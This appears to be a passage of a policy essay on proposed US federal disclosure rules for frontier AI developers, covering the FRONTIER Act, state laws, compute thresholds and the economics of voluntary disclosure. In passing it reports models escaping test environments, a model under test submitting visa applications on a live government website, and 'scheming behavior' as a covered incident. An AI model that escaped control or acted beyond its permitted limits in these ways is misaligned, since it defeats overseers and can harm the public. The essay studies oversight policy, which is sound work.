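# Federal disclosure rules for frontier AI developers: what a reporting regime for bioweapon and other catastrophic risks could look like

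## Frontier models, catastrophic risk and where federal law stands

Proposed federal disclosure rules would require frontier AI developers, the companies that build the largest AI models, to tell the US government, and in part the public, what they know about catastrophic risks. These risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, but as of 6 December 2026 no federal law or executive order required AI developers to disclose these risks.

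The main federal bill on the subject is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in July with four colleagues. Many of its terms come from the state laws, so its definitions are a reasonable introduction to the vocabulary.

### What a frontier model is

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total, called the training compute, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer.

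A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and 50,000 of them running together at full speed would need a little over three weeks. Few companies can pay for that much computing. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so the term applies even before the first training run is finished.

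Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less arbitrary. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developer usually adds further rounds that reward useful answers and completed tasks. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A thief who takes the weights therefore has the whole model, without the safeguards the company runs around it.

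Release is a separate, later event. The FRONTIER Act uses the term "deploy", which means giving someone outside the company access to the model so that they can use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. This excludes the developer's own use and access given to an outside tester mainly to evaluate the model. A company can use a model for its own coding and research for months before customers see it, or never release it.

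This gap between training and release is the main reason a developer learns of a dangerous ability before anyone else. A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being programmed in, so the developer has to discover them by running capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. During that period only the developer has the weights, the test results and the records of how its staff use the model. It can also test versions that lack the usual refusals and that customers normally never see. Outsiders can run their own tests once the model is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

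The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes some exceptions, which are agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what the models can do. That claim is too strong for models on sale, which anyone can test, but it seems close to right for unreleased ones.

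### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging more than $1 billion worth of property. The risk can come from the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases the model. A risk can meet this definition before anyone has been hurt. Because the definition covers development and storage, a model can also pose a catastrophic risk before its release.

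The harm must also arise from a single incident, so many small harms spread over a year fall outside the definition, however large their sum. This requirement was missing from the draft that the sponsors published in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares that draft with the state laws. The July bill includes it, as the state laws do. A crash in share prices does not count towards the billion, because the bill excludes lost equity value from "property".

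The incident must then involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

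The weapons clause concerns people who want to do harm and use the model as an assistant. The clause on unsupervised conduct can apply without such a person, so it fits AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Under that clause, an act is classified as it would be if a human had committed it. Evading control need not involve a crime, but the harm threshold still applies, so a model that escapes a test environment poses a catastrophic risk under the bill only if the escape could foreseeably lead to casualties or losses on the scale above.

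The federal definition adds the words "cyber weapon" to California's. In the text of the California law on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, the weapons clause ends with nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks appear only under conduct without human oversight. The federal wording therefore covers a criminal who directs a model step by step in building an attack tool, a case that is hard to fit into California's wording.

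The definition has three exclusions. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The third covers information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This last exclusion matters most for biology, where so much is in print. A developer can excuse its model by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

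The scope of the textbook exclusion is less clear, because the exclusion refers to "information" while the weapons clause refers to "assistance". Suppose a user describes a failed experiment and the model works out what went wrong. Every fact behind the answer may be in a library, even though the answer itself is not. On the more natural reading, such help still falls within the definition, but an agency or a court could decide otherwise.

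Suppose a company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide people with little training past the practical failures that normally stop them from producing a dangerous pathogen, with advice that no public source offers. If one release of that pathogen could foreseeably make more than 50 people seriously ill, the model clearly poses a catastrophic risk under the definition. A model that explains how a well-known disease spreads, much as a medical encyclopedia would, falls outside the definition because readers could get the same information without the model.

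A bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) covers a broader range of harms. It would put the testing of advanced AI under the Department of Energy and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the incidents it is meant to cover include "scheming behavior" by a model and serious erosion of civil liberties and of competition. The FRONTIER Act omits civil liberties and competition. Its shorter list is easier to apply but leaves out harms that some people would call catastrophic.

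### The documents

Most of the debate about disclosure concerns a few kinds of document. A safety framework, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written rules for finding, judging and reducing catastrophic risks in all its frontier models. A developer publishes a model report with a new model to describe the model's uses, tests and risks; US laws call this a "transparency report" and companies call it a "system card". An incident report tells the authorities about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model.

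All of these appear in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft followed those laws closely.

### Where the law stands

The federal government had a reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. His own Executive Order 14409 offers companies a review of new models before release, which the Congressional Research Service describes as voluntary. Congress had not replaced the rule by the summer of 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from June, listed only one AI bill as law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

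The states acted before the federal government. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the state measures in June. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three state laws had been enacted by 22 October.

| Date | Measure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, with a federal reporting duty | Rescinded 20 January 2025 |
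| 2025 | California, SB 53 | Enacted |
| 2025 | New York, RAISE Act | Enacted |
| 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | In force; voluntary for developers |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions led to the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced; in committee |
| September 2026 | Senate drafts | No agreed bill; talks stalled in late September |
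| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Summary published; full text to follow |
| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Outline published; bill text to follow |
| January 2027 | New Congress, with a change of control | Bills not yet passed lapse |

The Great American AI Act was a draft that covered workforce policy, cybersecurity and AI-related layoffs as well as frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan took out the part on frontier models and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill as of September beyond its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had wanted a committee session on the bill that month. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, he also wanted to add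 language on keeping models contained, after an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to come, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined a rival measure, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could keep stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on the same matters, and the *Section-by-Section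 Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names those of California, New York and Illinois as its targets.

The Senate's work is harder to follow because much of it is on unpublished drafts. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The same week, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate among senators over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on the measure closest to a pure disclosure rule, under which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would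 enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

All of these texts are short of time, because every bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Sponsors then have to reintroduce their bills before committees under new leadership. Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules than the old one produced, but a bill would still have to survive the president's veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. An override takes two thirds of both chambers. Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax", so a veto is a credible threat. Londono, who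 writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that threat to push Congress towards light regulation, which he also favours. The two House texts of 19 November were probably written with the next Congress in mind, since neither is a full bill yet and the old Congress has about six weeks left.

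## What stays hidden without a federal duty, and the case for leaving it so

Before working out the details of a bill, Congress has to decide whether a federal duty to disclose is needed. Market pressure might lead developers to disclose this information without one. Developers already give the government some access to their models voluntarily, and three states have their own disclosure requirements. A federal duty makes sense only if important information would otherwise stay hidden and the drawbacks of requiring its disclosure are acceptable.

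### Why good companies might disclose unasked

The best argument that no law is needed comes from economics. Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can profit by keeping quiet about it, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In one of his examples, a seller offers apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If he promises at least six on the label, buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, even if he has no competitors.

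Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. Economists call it the "unraveling" argument. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives a short version for firms, in which the firm with the best news discloses first, then the firm with the second best, and so on.

Suppose four AI developers have models with risk ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. Customers prefer safer models and know that the four ratings exist, but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own rating and can prove it for free. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 2.5, for each. The developers at 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. Customers now assume 3.5 for the two that are still silent, which makes the developer at 3 look worse than it is, so it publishes too. The last developer can stay silent, but customers now know that its rating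 is 4.

Grossman built his model to find out what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying. In the model, it adds nothing if the seller knows the quality of his product, buyers know that he knows, and anyone can check his claim afterwards at negligible cost.

### Where the argument fails for catastrophic risk

The first difficulty is verifying what a developer says. Grossman himself contrasted facts that a doctor can document, such as where he trained, with a boast like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify. A developer's statement that its model gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon is close to the boast. The test result depends on how skilled the testers were, which tasks they chose and whether the model's refusals were switched off, and outsiders cannot rerun the test on an unreleased model.

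Disclosure also costs money. Staff must write the documents and lawyers must read them, and a frank report can produce bad headlines or help a competitor. In the example, if customers assume that any company that doesn't publish has the worst rating, 4, the developer rated 3 gains only one point by publishing. If publishing costs it more than that point is worth, it won't publish, and customers can no longer tell it from the developer rated 4.

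Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that buyers know whether the seller has anything to disclose. This seems to me the most important failure for AI, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular test. Suppose each of the four developers has only an even chance of having measured its rating. Those that measured a 1 or a 2 still publish. The silent group then includes companies that never tested, whose ratings average 2.5, and companies that tested and found a 3 or a 4. Two thirds of the silent group never tested, so customers put the risk of a silent company at about 2.8. A developer that measured a 3 or a 4 looks safer by saying nothing, so the unraveling stops halfway.

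Finally, the harm falls mostly on people who are not customers. A bank buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for a model that is useless to a bioterrorist, because that does not make it a better coding assistant. If customers do not value the difference between a 1 and a 4, the developer at 1 gains nothing by publishing, and the process never starts. Disclosure can also fail when customers do care and publishing is free. According to *Strategic information disclosure*, an economics paper on products with several attributes, better-informed buyers can intensify price competition, so even a firm with a good product may prefer not to disclose.

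### The voluntary record

The broadest measurement of what AI companies publish is an annual index. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the handling of security incidents. They asked the companies to report on their own practices and collected the public information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

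The fall from 58 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025. Much of the earlier rise also came from facts that companies first released in reports they wrote for the index. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

The index also measures transparency in general. Only ten of its 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and on safeguards built into the model, so a company could lose many points without publishing any less about biological weapons. Companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests, but they often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

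The spread of scores fits the theory and its limits fairly well. IBM scored 95, and the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments can ask questions and buy elsewhere. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If unraveling were occurring, the most open of the five would have moved ahead and forced the others to follow.

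Some model reports have also come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. A report that arrives after launch cannot inform anyone's decision about whether to use the model at launch, and until it arrives, outsiders cannot tell whether it is late or will never come. Publication was voluntary in all three cases, which came before California's law took effect in January 2026.

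Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In October 2026 Anthropic told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Such disclosures may be becoming less public, however. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, found uneven progress and noted that developers increasingly share information privately.

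### What the government gets by agreement

Some of that private information goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office is the obvious place for the government to learn about biological risk. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, and its priorities include biosecurity and chemical weapons.

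The center is also very small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April a newly hired director lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will lead the center to soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others hope that it will bring more money and attention. Either way, developers can decline to sign the testing agreements.

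Executive Order 14409 set up a second voluntary channel. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the following steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
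3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days end with the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that grants access for three days has still taken part. The order expressly rules out using any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it requires no one to publish anything.

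The threshold depends on cyber abilities alone, and the order does not mention biology. A model that was outstanding at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, however dangerous it was. The testing framework that followed also focuses on hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

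The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may therefore face more pressure in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests, but such pressure works only once officials know there is something to worry about.

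In September the White House added a pact with the industry, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under the pact, each company sets up internal controls, hires an independent external auditor to assess them, and forms a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Outside auditors would be a real gain, but their findings go to the company's directors, and none of these steps sends them to the government or the public.

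In October a White House task force went further and called the reporting of security incidents mandatory. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement. Even if enforced, the requirement would not cover a worrying result in a biology test, because that is not a security incident.

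If a developer finds before release that its model can guide a novice through the practical steps of making a pathogen, no federal rule requires it to tell anyone. The federal government depends on the company's goodwill and on one small office to find out.

### The case against a duty

Opponents of a duty usually start with compliance costs, which look modest for the companies in question. Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million processor-hours on the fast chips described earlier, or some $56 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Real runs cost more because chips never work at full speed. A reporting staff of ten, at $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year, about 5% of the cost of the cheapest training run the law would cover. The objection gets stronger if Congress lowers the threshold, or if developers have to write separate reports for Washington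 and for each state. Both are better reasons to design the duty carefully than to reject it.

Trade secrets are a more serious worry. A full account of how a company tests its model can reveal how it built the model, and competitors abroad would read it closely. Confidential filing partly solves this, since a federal agency can receive details that the public version omits. But a government database of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers, a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises even for the voluntary scheme. The sensible response is to collect less and guard it better. An agency needs to know what a model can do and how the developer found out, which rarely requires details of how the model was trained.

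A duty could also discourage testing. The lecture notes *Ec515 Module13* explain why, and the four developers illustrate it. Suppose the law makes companies publish any rating they have measured. Customers then assume 2.5 for a company that has not tested, and a test will also give 2.5 on average, so a company that pays for one gains nothing. Without the law, a company can publish a 1 or a 2 and hide a 3 or a 4. Customers then rate it about 2.2 on average if it tests and 2.8 if it does not, so it gains by testing. This is a good argument against a rule that covers only results a company already has, but the law could fix the problem by requiring the test as well as the result.

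The evidence of harm is thin. No publicly known incident involving an AI model has come near the FRONTIER Act's harm threshold, and Congress has often regretted laws written for imagined dangers. But developers hold the best evidence about the danger. Wan and colleagues note that several companies have said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. If that is right, the dangerous abilities already exist and safeguards are preventing their use, yet outsiders have little way to judge how good those safeguards are. The public likewise learned of the 2026 escapes of models from their test environments largely through the companies involved. Opponents who demand proof of harm before any duty to disclose are asking outsiders for evidence that only developers can collect. Still, uncertain evidence supports a duty to report much better than it supports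 a licensing system, which would cost far more if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

Existing liability might substitute for a federal disclosure duty, because a company that negligently helps to cause a disaster can be sued, and that prospect should make it careful. Liability is worth keeping, but it comes after the event and does little to inform anyone beforehand. Grossman's paper describes a similar mechanism: when buyers cannot check quality, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and a seller who refuses reveals that his product is poor. Liability resembles a warranty that the law imposes on everyone. It works for cars, which break down often, and each breakdown costs little. A pandemic could cost more than any developer is worth, so the company would never pay all the damages, and the victims would have trouble proving that the model's advice made the difference. The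 fear of lawsuits can also make a company reluctant to write down what it finds.

I think the existence of state laws is a stronger objection to a federal duty than most of these. Those laws already reach the largest developers, and federal officials can read the model reports published for California, so a federal duty that merely copied them would add little. But states lack access to classified intelligence and to federal laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, so a state office is poorly placed to judge whether a biology result is alarming. The FRONTIER Act would also displace the state laws, and if Congress did that without putting a federal duty in their place, the country would return to relying on voluntary disclosure, as it did in 2025.

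One objection to a disclosure duty is that openness could make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The weaker team drops its safety to zero to try to catch up. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which is the highest level that still lets it win. If the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

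The effect of information depends on how far the teams' capabilities can differ. Working through the two-team case gives these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

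Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and also found that knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk.

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for disclosure law, because a developer already knows roughly how good its own model is. The added danger between them ranges from zero to nine percentage points, so the effect is real in some conditions but smaller than the headline result suggests. The theoretical model also leaves out any government that could step in when a company cuts its safety level, and giving a government that chance is a large part of the reason for disclosure. Drafters can still use the objection to decide what to keep out of public reports. A company could well skip its tests if it learns that a rival is a month from a breakthrough, but it has no such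 reason to hurry if it learns that the rival's safeguards failed a biology test.

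## Choosing which developers must report, and to which agency

If Congress creates a duty to report, it needs a rule for which developers must do so, and that rule has to work before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Training compute is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it while planning a training run, months before there is a model to test. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

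### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text in the training data, each about three quarters of an English word. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights, called the active weights, to process each token. For each token, the computer multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

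Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. With 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, 20% above the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, so both models would face its stricter duties.

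Because the FRONTIER Act also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards good answers), a company cannot stay under the 10^26 threshold by stopping the first run at 9 × 10^25 and calling the rest a product update. But the bill doesn't make clear how much of reinforcement learning counts. The model first writes its attempts, which takes two operations per active parameter per token, and then trains on them, which takes six. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters has used 8.4 × 10^25 operations in its first run and then goes through reinforcement learning on 6 trillion tokens. Its total is 1.03 × 10^26 if both steps count, just over the threshold, but 9.8 × 10^25 if only the second does. The bill's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes both, but a developer near the threshold has an obvious reason to disagree, so Congress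 should settle the point in the text.

### What the compute line misses

Distillation is the easiest way to keep a capable model below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of these answers takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, under 2% of the threshold, and the bill does not clearly count the large model's computing toward that total. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

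The threshold also excludes the computing a model uses while answering. Many models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer or when many copies work in parallel. Generating ten million tokens of reasoning takes a model with 100 billion active parameters about 2 × 10^18 operations, a fifty-millionth of the threshold. So the same model could fail a test of dangerous capabilities when given little computing and pass it when given more, with no change in its training compute.

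Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace holds, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 will take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later.

The bill also leaves out specialised tools that design proteins or genomes, because it covers only foundation models. President Biden's 2023 order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, was trained with about ten times that many operations, which was still about a hundredth of the order's general threshold.

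These gaps would be serious in a licensing law, where the threshold decides who may release a model. They matter less for a reporting duty, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to file some paperwork. The threshold identifies the companies worth asking tolerably well, but it is a poor guide to which of their models are dangerous. A company that crosses it should therefore also have to report on its smaller models distilled from a frontier model.

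### Sorting companies by size

The laws then assign heavier duties to frontier developers above certain financial thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, and very large ones must hire a licensed outside verifier.

| Text | Tier | Test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations |
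| FRONTIER Act | Large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, within 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, within 36 months |
| June draft | Frontier developer | Compute line plus over $50 million revenue |
| June draft | Large | Over $500 million revenue |
| California, SB 53 | Large | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |

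The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both count affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its AI work to a subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act's revenue figures are three-year totals, which makes the $50 million test very easy to meet, since it averages less than $17 million a year. Whether most companies must report will depend on the spending test.

Two invented firms, Corvid Labs and Halden Software, have each trained a model just above the compute threshold. Corvid is a young AI company that has spent $4 billion on development in three years and taken in $150 million. The FRONTIER Act treats it as large, but California's SB 53 does not. Halden sells accounting programs, has revenue of $2 billion a year and has spent $600 million on AI in three years. It is large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. The federal test seems better here, since Corvid is much more likely to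 find a dangerous new ability.

A laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years, sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would fall below the revenue line in both texts, so neither would require a safety framework from it. It would also publish no model reports, because the FRONTIER Act requires them only when a developer makes a model available to others. Its only reporting duty would be for incidents. Such a laboratory is plausible, because Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test.

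### A register of developers

Large developers would also have to register. Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices and contact people. A privately held company must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded one names only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the facts change or a frontier model changes hands. New York and Illinois have similar filings, and the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the June draft left them out.

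The bill creates a register rather than a licensing system, because it gives officials no express power to refuse a complete filing. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending a billion dollars on AI could treat as a minor expense. The attorney general could probably also ask a court to order compliance, which would worry a company more.

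Smaller frontier developers do not register. The government might first hear of one when it releases a model or reports an incident. The government would learn of these developers sooner if any company that begins a training run above 10^26 operations had to file a one-page notice, which would add almost no burden.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. Every two years, the Under Secretary must review whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

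This fits poorly with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for gains in algorithm and hardware efficiency. Those gains will often justify lowering the compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2028 is as capable in virology as the largest models of 2026, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

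The restriction protects small companies from an agency that keeps expanding its own authority, and a company planning a long training run benefits from knowing that the compute threshold will not later be lowered to cover it. But Congress could provide that protection in other ways, such as by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold only after public comment and six months' notice, and never below 10^25. If Congress insists on thresholds that only rise, it should start with a lower one, because officials could not correct a threshold that starts too high.

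### Foreign and open-weight developers

The FRONTIER Act applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, whether or not the entity is American. It is unclear whether the act would reach the best Chinese models in practice.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it about three months behind the best closed models on the market. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. K3.1 Pro would need more than 33 times as much compute to cross the law's threshold, so a model close to the frontier in ability could well not be covered. If it is over the threshold, American officials still have no practical way to inspect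 the training records, and a fine would have little effect on a company with few assets in the United States.

Alibaba is easier to reach. It launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, so customers have to use a service that Alibaba controls, and the company has an American cloud business that a court could fine or restrict. When a model's weights are open, any American company can run it on its own machines. That company is not a frontier developer because it has not trained a model, so the bill imposes no requirements on it.

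Deciding who must report is harder when the American company modifies the model. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese open-weight models. If a start-up fine-tunes a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, a literal reading of the bill could make the start-up a frontier developer, because the original training run counts towards the total. It would then have to report on a model whose original training it never saw. Congress could avoid this by copying the European Commission's guidelines, which treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

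For foreign open-weight models, downloading the weights and testing them is a better option for the government than waiting for reports. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But officials then learn of a danger only after the weights are public. American developers would have to report earlier, because the bill lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new model report.

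### The reporting duty of 2023

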